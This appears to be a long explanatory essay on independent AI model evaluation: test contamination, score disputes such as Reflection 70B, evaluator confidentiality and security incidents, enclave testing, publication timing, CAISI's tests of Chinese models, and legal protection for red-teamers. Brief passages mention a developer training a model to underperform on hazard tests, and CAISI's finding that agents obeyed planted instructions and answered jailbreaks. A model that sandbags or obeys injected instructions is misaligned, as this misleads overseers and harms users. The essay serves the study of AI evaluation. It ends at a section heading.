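This kind of review depends on letting competitors see everything, including the test data. An evaluator with a hidden test set could let competitors inspect a developer's code but not the test questions.

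### SecureBio's held-back questions

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, regularly runs models on two groups of its own questions and compares the scores. It keeps one group, the holdout set, entirely to itself. It uses the other group more widely and shares some of those questions with collaborators. A much higher score on the more widely used group suggests contamination.

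SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unique pieces of text, in its tests so that it can search for copies that have leaked onto the internet. It withholds the answers from developers, forbids them to train on any of its questions, and reports only overall scores so that they can't work on individual items.

On a test of dangerous knowledge, unlike on ARC, a developer may prefer a low score, since a high one could delay the launch or require stronger safeguards. If a company had trained its model to fail or refuse the circulating questions, the model would score higher on the holdout set than on those questions. SecureBio's comparison could reveal this mismatch as well.

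SecureBio does not publish a limit like ARC Prize's, and a small holdout set can fail to reveal even a large effect from leaked answers. Suppose there were 200 circulating questions and 50 in the holdout set, and an uncontaminated model would get 60 per cent of each set right. The standard error of the difference would be 7.7 points, so leaked answers would have to raise the score on the circulating questions by about 15 points before the gap was clearly more than chance. A larger holdout set would help, but writing good questions about dangerous biology takes experts, and SecureBio can't use the reserved questions elsewhere.

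### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the New York startup HyperWrite, announced a free language model called Reflection 70B. HyperWrite had built it by further training one of Meta's Llama models to check its own answers before replying. Shumer called Reflection 70B "the world's top open-source model" and published scores that put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on several well-known tests. No outside evaluator had confirmed the scores before the announcement.

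Artificial Analysis ran the public version within about a day. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored the same as Meta's older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload of the weights, according to VentureBeat (2024), and gave Artificial Analysis access to a version on a private interface. That version scored much higher, but still below what HyperWrite had claimed. Artificial Analysis reported this result but warned that it could not verify "exactly what we were testing".

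The warning mattered most in the report because HyperWrite could have been running a different model from the one it had released. HyperWrite then uploaded new weights, which again did significantly worse than the private version. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that users also found signs that the interface sometimes passed questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

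The original scores had come from Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI supplied the training data and ran the private interface. Shumer had a small investment in Glaive. On 10 September Shumer apologised for getting ahead of events, and Chaudhary admitted that the scores "haven't been reproducible so far". About three weeks later Chaudhary published the weights, the training data and the evaluation code. Chaudhary denied using Claude and reported a bug in the code that had raised some of the scores. A second report from VentureBeat (2024) gives both sets of figures:

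| Test | September claim | Chaudhary's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said all but two of the original scores had been reproduced. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked to host the model, pointed out that at least four had changed. The bug explains the lower scores on the two mathematics tests, but not why Artificial Analysis had found the public version so much weaker. The new figures, like the original ones, came from the developer. Shumer later conceded that the model had not achieved the scores first reported.

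It is still possible that nobody meant to deceive anyone. Two people in a hurry could have produced most of this through a bug in their scoring code and confusion over which weights were which. Either way, rerunning the released weights before the announcement would have shown the problem. Reflection 70B was downloadable, so Artificial Analysis could at least test the public version without HyperWrite's help. With a closed model, an evaluator has nothing to compare the private interface with. ARC Prize deals with this by testing only commercial models from companies it trusts, a condition that a small startup with a closed model and a remarkable score would have trouble meeting.

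### Accurate scores and useful tests

A verified score applies only to the system that the evaluator ran. The early version of o3 scored 76 and 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but the versions OpenAI released did worse, with the medium setting scoring 53 per cent. ARC Prize had tested a different model, or at least a more expensive way of using it. Even the same weights can perform differently on different companies' servers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times on each of several hosting services and found surprisingly large differences. A customer who chooses a model by its verified score may therefore get slightly worse performance than the evaluator measured.

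A rerun also does not settle a dispute about marking. An ARC grid is either right or wrong, but people have to judge a mathematical proof and can disagree about the marks, as they did over AI companies' results on Olympiad problems.

The test may also measure the wrong thing, even if every score is accurate. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries in the 2020 contest together solved 49 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible programs until one fitted. Nearly half of the tasks may therefore have rewarded computing power more than reasoning. ARC Prize found this weakness by pooling the results of all the entries, and rerunning any single entry would not have revealed it.

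## Secrecy before publication, and when to announce

An evaluator that is still checking a score has up to three secrets to keep: the test questions, the developer's unreleased model and the score itself.

A developer that obtained the questions could contaminate its model's training data, even by accident, if it later trained on customer conversation logs that contained them. A thief who gained access to an unreleased model could use it before the developer had finished its safeguards, or tell a rival what it can do and when it will launch. Someone who learns early that a model will top a leaderboard could profit by buying the developer's shares or betting on the result in a prediction market. If an early score is wrong, the developer may have shown it to investors before anyone finds the mistake.

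### METR's rules for its own staff

METR has published the confidentiality rules it was using in February 2026. The rules sort information into six levels, from public to accessible only to the people on one project. The most restricted information includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it and which company built it. Staff begin the name of each document and chat channel with its level.

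When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its responses. They also work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open. This keeps the score secret too, because colleagues can't work out how well the model did without seeing its responses.

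New METR employees practise on mock questions from someone trying to get information out of them. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them. It warns staff that the screens outside meeting rooms display the names of calendar entries, and that some rooms have poor soundproofing. It also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets where METR may have inside knowledge. Even a forecaster who doesn't care about the money could reveal something if other users know where they work.

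Staff should not confirm that METR has no access to a model, either. Suppose a journalist asks about five companies, and a METR researcher truthfully says no to four and declines to comment on the fifth. The journalist now knows that METR has access to the fifth company's model, so the researcher has to decline to comment on all five.

METR similarly asks staff not to make remarks about the industry such as "no lab is close to being able to do this" outside official communications, because a listener could infer something about the unreleased models the staff have seen. The rule makes sense, but it also means that a researcher who has seen something alarming must leave any warning to METR's official communications.

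### Two security incidents

In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the application, which had a flaw that switched off the login without warning. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets a program use a commercial model. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

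METR didn't notice the theft because its own evaluations use a lot of computing, and unreleased models often produce strange errors anyway. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that would have revealed it. The damage was limited because the key worked only on public models and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

The May incident was potentially worse. Someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR's public website had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some sensitive output, a category that covers output from private models and models' hidden reasoning. METR took the faulty service down after the tip, then restored it a few days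 later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found the flaw and reported it to METR, which paid a reward.

METR believes that the attackers never discovered the flaw and that nobody took sensitive data in either incident. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft. Codenames and secret code copies could not have helped in May, since someone had already put the output in the wrong database. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems. A developer deciding whether to give a small nonprofit access to an unreleased model would still have reason to ask about both incidents and METR's response.

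### Zero data retention and Claude Fable 5

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and that is usually where the test questions are at risk. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer's systems process each question and return the answer without storing either, so there is no log for employees to read, engineers to train on or hackers to steal.

Zero retention also leaves no stored data for a court to demand. During the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch.

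ARC Prize requires model providers to agree to delete the test data, but it can't inspect their servers to check that they do. It also turns off web search during tests, since a model could leak a hidden puzzle by searching for it.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and stopped offering zero retention on it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep every prompt and response for 30 days, whichever cloud service the customer used. Anthropic said that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in certain cases, such as when automated systems flagged a conversation as potentially harmful, and Anthropic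 logged each access.

ARC Prize refused to run its hidden tasks on these terms. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Some other evaluators also held back their private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before the release and ranked the model first on its index on launch day.

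The terms would have been even harder on an evaluator of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's systems are built to flag questions about biological weapons and hacking, but are unlikely to flag a puzzle about coloured grids. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. According to The Batch, Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, so it would probably have kept the most sensitive test questions longest and let people read them.

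Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised a system that would store the data in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

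The pressure to change the policy seems to have come mainly from large businesses. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including some of the biggest American banks, and its announcement does not mention test questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the models. ARC Prize had the same complaint as the banks, but it probably could not have changed the policy alone.

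ARC Prize eventually tested the model. In November 2026 its *Results* table, which reports scores on the hidden semi-private tasks, listed Fable 5 with 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize dates the entry 9 June, the day the model came out, but does not say when it ran the test or on what terms. The simplest explanation is that it ran the tasks after Anthropic restored zero retention.

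But it may have been earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, a report on a model released in July, cites an ARC Prize figure of around 20 per cent for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize could have got that figure from the public games, which it does not need to protect.

Evaluators will still have to trust Anthropic under its permanent system. An evaluator's questions would stay in the evaluator's own storage, under its own encryption keys, but Anthropic's software would scan them for misuse. The Batch points out that software has to read the data to do that, even if no employee does.

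### Testing with both sides blind

Another approach is to run the test on a computer that neither side can look into. Google DeepMind announced a trial of this on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first on a proprietary frontier-class model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the test, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The two evaluators were AVERI, which used unreleased questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own.

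The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose processor encrypts the memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies exactly which program is running inside. A test in such an enclave generally goes like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test. Both can read its code.
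2. The developer encrypts the model's weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware issues an attestation. Each side checks that this is the program it approved, and only then sends its key to the enclave.
4. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the weights and the questions, puts the questions to the model and collects the responses.
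5. The program sends out only what both sides agreed to in advance, such as the responses or a score for the evaluator.

In the trial, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or responses. The same setup would have solved ARC Prize's problem with Fable 5, because the developer would have had nothing to retain.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal, because the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. Google supplied both the sealed computer and the service that verified it, and would have been well placed to exploit any flaw in the hardware. Using another company's cloud would reassure the evaluators more, but Google would then have to trust a competitor with its weights.

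An evaluator that can't see the weights also can't tell whether the sealed model is the one customers get. To check, it could send both the enclave and the public service some questions it doesn't mind revealing. If the answers differed much, it would have reason to suspect a swap like the one users alleged with Reflection 70B.

The program could leak the questions, for example by copying one into an error message that leaves the enclave. Both sides therefore need someone competent to read the code. The developer's engineers also can't see the responses, so they can't point out that a wrong setting cut them short. The evaluator has to find such mistakes alone or give up some of the secrecy.

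In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither risked exposing a secret. Google DeepMind and its partners went further by using real secrets, though Flash-Lite is a small model and Google had already released it. A developer would risk much more by using the weights of its best unreleased system.

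### ARC Prize's 30-day rule

ARC Prize has set itself a limit of 30 days to publish a score. The 30 days start when testing ends if the model is already public, or on the release date if the model was tested before release. Sponsors cannot add an embargo, an agreed period during which nobody may announce the result.

Suppose ARC Prize finishes testing an unreleased model on 1 March and the developer releases it on 1 June. The score is due by 1 July, four months after the test. If the developer never releases the model, the score is never due, so a company could test a disappointing model, drop it and build another without this rule requiring the first score to be published.

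ARC Prize often publishes much sooner than it has to, which leaves it less time to test. It published its scores for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that, because of the short testing window, ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 at only one of the two reasoning settings it used on the older tests.

A dispute the same month shows what a few more weeks might have achieved. ARC Prize had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On 29 July, 20 days after the model's release, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting keeps the model's reasoning between moves, as the adapter for GPT-6.2 Astra later did, and the other summarises older material to save space. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same standard setup for every model to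 keep the comparison fair.

ARC Prize's policy now allows both kinds of result, with separate labels. If ARC Prize had waited and run both versions in July, readers would have been better informed from the start. But the two sides disagreed about what the test should measure, and waiting would not have settled that.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

ARC Prize can set a timetable because nobody else has its hidden tasks. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, had less control in July 2025. Once the students had sat the exam in Australia, any company could try the problems and announce its model's results.

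OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tested models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, and both reported 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind had entered officially, and the IMO's markers graded its answers. OpenAI had not entered; it tested its model itself and published the result before any official verification, according to Davies (2025), in *Did Google DeepMind or OpenAI win gold*. The researcher Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's score on 19 July. Google DeepMind announced its score two days later, after the IMO had certified it.

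The companies gave different accounts of what the IMO had asked for, and Willison quotes both in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the IMO's board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the recognition they deserved.

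Noam Brown of OpenAI said that before announcing, the company spoke to one IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI published at about 6 p.m. Australian eastern time, after the ceremony had finished. Brown said that nobody had asked the company to wait longer. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest that used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, an option Brown said the IMO never offered it.

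Both accounts may be true. The board could have sent its full request to the companies taking part officially, while OpenAI heard only the shorter version from one member. Willison later corrected a rumour that Google DeepMind was merely waiting for its publicity department. Thang Luong, a Google DeepMind researcher, said the company waited out of respect for the students, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

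If Brown is right, OpenAI did what it was asked to do for the students. It had not entered the official process, so it had no official verification to wait for. Google DeepMind's score was better supported, but OpenAI got the first headlines. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they are better off staying outside the official process. The IMO can make a delay a condition of entry, but that condition doesn't apply to companies that don't enter.

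### Accuracy and early warning

For an ordinary ranking, waiting a week or two to check a score seems clearly worthwhile. People remember a wrong score even after it is corrected, and a customer can usually wait a few days to choose a model. A full month is harder to justify at the current pace of releases. ARC Prize dates OpenAI's GPT-6 to 2 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.1, to 29 September. A GPT-6 score published on the thirtieth day would have met the rule, but OpenAI would already have replaced the model.

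A finding that a model is dangerous is different, because a warning doesn't need a precise score. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into 40 per cent of a set of realistic company networks, and further checks might move that figure by ten points either way. The developer and the government would want to know immediately, and they would respond in much the same way at 30 per cent as at 50. The public also has a claim to hear quickly, but an early announcement could tell criminals which model to use before the developer has fixed its safeguards.

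METR handled its own security incidents in two stages. When it discovered the March theft, it alerted the AI company whose credits the attacker had used, and kept it informed during the investigation. It told the public at the end of August. Evaluators could treat dangerous findings the same way, warning privately at once and reporting publicly by a fixed date. A five-month delay would be too long if people were already using the model.

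The publication deadline would also have to apply to models that a developer uses internally and does not release. ARC Prize counts its deadline from a model's release, which does little harm when the result is a puzzle score. But a model that is good at breaking into networks can do damage from inside the company, or after someone steals it. Counting the deadline from the end of the test would cover such a model, though the developer might then refuse to let the evaluator test it.

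## Testing and publishing without the developer's permission

A developer can prevent a test only while it controls access to the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. A developer that sells access to a closed model can still cancel an evaluator's account, but it doesn't approve each test its customers run and usually doesn't know about them.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

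The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan told it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Many of these have downloadable weights, so CAISI can test them without asking the developers for permission.

Its September 2025 report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek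 model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. To combine nine benchmarks into one number, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

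p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it odds of 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, a 93 per cent chance.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |
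| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 90% |
| Three school mathematics contests | 96–100% | 96–97% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the first three tests produce most of the gap. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, so these three of the nine tests carry half the total weight. CAISI also ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest. On a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, the lag is three to seven months.

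They are right that the figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. But the mathematics scores are all too close to 100 to distinguish the two models, and PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are the two tests that CAISI kept or obtained as hidden sets, so they would have been the hardest for DeepSeek to train on. CAISI also says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. V4 was probably further behind than DeepSeek's figures implied, though nine benchmarks are too few to support an estimate as precise as eight months.

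Brand and Lambert also complain that CAISI runs every model in the same simple software, while customers use tools the models have trained with. This probably lowers the scores of both American and Chinese models, and it is hard to tell which group loses more.

CAISI takes some care over settings. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on its own servers, in the compressed format that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. It applied Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. It also used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Z.ai had published all this with the model, so CAISI did not need its agreement to use it. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

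For the American side of the comparison, CAISI did need access that ordinary customers don't have, because it measured the capabilities of three American models with their system-level safeguards off.

CAISI can test a Chinese model less thoroughly before its weights are released. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes ran only some of their tests and based the overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They still found that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

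### Politics and the publication pause

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, who builds open models, called the report a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford complained that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, but the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hartford also objected that outsiders can't reproduce results from CAISI's private tests, which is a fair objection but applies to every hidden test set.

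CAISI has also published results unfavourable to American companies. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

CAISI can publish without DeepSeek's permission but not without the US government's. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented a new executive order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also describes the halt. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish, and his office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing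 Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports appeared in July, so the pause either ended quickly or didn't cover Chinese models. But these reports contain no scores for how often the models repeat Chinese government propaganda. In the 2025 report, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official narratives four times as often as American models did. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department whether CAISI would test for this again.

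### Terms of service and suspended accounts

An evaluator who tests a closed model has to accept the developer's terms. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five developers prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included bypassing a model's safeguards. Evaluators have to try to bypass those safeguards to test whether they work.

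The developer can then close the account or, in principle, sue for breach of contract. Losing the account can be serious for a researcher whose other projects use the same model. Tests through the ordinary chat website face further obstacles, such as message limits and software that detects automated visitors. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, points out that the paid programming interface is not a full substitute. The website may remember earlier conversations or add its own safety filters, so the same model can give a patient and a researcher different answers.

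*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. It found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had programmes for researchers, but each company chose whom to admit, and applicants without contacts there might never get a reply. Midjourney had suspended the account of Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator could produce close copies of film stills.

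The evidence that such policies deter research is mostly anecdotal. Longpre et al. drew it from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who would all benefit from freer access. They describe researchers who put off projects, chose less sensitive topics or showed their findings only to close contacts. Their account is plausible, but nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to do.

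### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Because a company can't easily distinguish a researcher asking for bomb instructions from a criminal doing the same, Longpre and colleagues suggest that it either let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or give reasons for each suspension and offer a proper appeal.

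More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor in March 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supported one. However, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any organisation that has adopted the standard. The standard covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a bank could authorise tests of its own chatbot but could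 not stop the company that supplied the underlying model from closing the tester's account.

The US government has done less. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers research on, for example, racial bias in a model's answers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt such research from the ban on breaking digital locks, because it thought the real obstacle was companies' control over researchers' accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes laws that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, and notes that developers could offer the same protections in their contracts now.

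### Clauses against publishing test results

Software companies have also tried to forbid customers from publishing test results. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a licence term barring customers from disclosing benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies copied this "DeWitt clause", and some kept it for decades. Databricks dropped its version in 2021.

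In January 2003, a New York trial court ruled that a similar clause was deceptive. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers on its disks and website not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its approval. When the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall, Network Associates cited the clause and demanded a retraction. The state's attorney general then sued. The clause appeared under the words "rules and regulations", which could make customers think that the law forbade such reviews. The licence itself contained no such ban, and said that it was the entire agreement.

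The court ordered Network Associates to stop using the clause because its wording was misleading. The court therefore did not decide whether a company could enforce a clear ban in the licence itself.

CrowdStrike, a security software maker, later tried to enforce such restrictions against a professional evaluator. It had paid the testing firm NSS Labs for private tests and disputed how NSS ran them. NSS then obtained the software through a reseller for a public comparison, although CrowdStrike's terms restricted such testing. In February 2017, just before NSS was to present the results at a conference, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to block them. The judge refused because CrowdStrike had not shown that publication would cause it irreparable harm, and NSS published its results, which gave the software a poor rating.

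The two companies settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew the rating and said it had not properly configured the product with its preventive features switched on. A retraction made in a settlement is weaker evidence than a new test, but the admission was specific. The Delaware court never decided whether CrowdStrike's restrictions were valid. NSS had also brought an antitrust case in California against CrowdStrike, two other security companies and an industry group, accusing them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. It settled with CrowdStrike and dropped the remaining claims in December 2019, so the court never decided whether the defendants had conspired.

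The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product's performance. It would probably protect a blogger who tests a chatbot. A company or nonprofit that signs up in its own name is less clearly covered, because the Act refers to individuals.

Bans on publishing test results don't seem to be common in AI developers' public terms. The overview by Davidson and colleagues sorts the five companies' restrictions into 15 categories, from weapons to misinformation, and none concerns test results. This is only weak evidence, because a company could put such a ban in a separate business contract.

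Cloud companies that resell models may add their own conditions. In 2024 Amazon's cloud terms let customers publish benchmarks if they disclosed everything needed to repeat the tests and let Amazon test their products in return. These terms are much fairer than a DeWitt clause, but an evaluator with a hidden test set could not comply without revealing its questions.

### Compulsory evaluation in the European Union

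Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whether or not the developer agrees. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consult a board of member states' representatives first. It can test a model only if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

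The Commission can then demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

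The Act allows testing without the developer's consent, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish a score. Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets. The Commission could order a developer to restrict a model without telling customers how the model did in each test.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators more say over publication. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its written reasoning.

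Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing findings. In return, the evaluators must not misuse people's data or deliberately disrupt the service, and must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure the developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

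This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. But each developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so it may exclude critics it dislikes. The promises also bind only the companies that sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

### Wrong settings, corrections and dangerous detail

If evaluators always needed consent, the developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. Alder, the imaginary company that advertised a score of 68 per cent, would have good reason to turn down a test on which it expected to get 60. Customers about to pay for a model have a good claim to know how it does on such a test, and so do people whose employer or government uses it.

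The main risk for the evaluator is a wrong setting, as NSS's retraction showed in security software. The mathematics prompt for GLM-5.2 shows that a small omission can also lower a language model's score by several points. CAISI's precaution of first reproducing the developer's own scores takes little effort and catches gross mistakes, but it can miss others. With DeepSeek V4, CAISI reproduced the score on a written science exam, which is weak evidence that it had set the model up well for long hacking tasks. Publishing the settings lets the developer and others find the remaining errors, even when the questions have to stay secret.

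Developers also object that they have no chance to correct mistakes. An evaluator can send them a draft and give them a week to comment without letting them stop publication. NSS withdrew its rating more than two years after publishing it, by which time many buyers had presumably read it.

Publishing dangerous details requires more caution. Warning the developer privately before publication works best for a closed model, because the developer may be able to block a dangerous prompt within days. Waiting helps much less when the weights are downloadable, since nobody can recall copies people already have. The evaluator can still publish the success rate and leave out the prompt, much as the report on Kimi K3 described how far the model got in the simulated attack but gave no instructions for repeating it. That report came out four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

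## Notice, redaction and veto in agreements with developers

A developer that gives an evaluator access ordinary customers don't get usually receives some control over what the evaluator publishes. That control can range from a week to comment on a draft to a right to block the report. METR has worked under both kinds of terms since 2025.

### Reports that need the developer's approval

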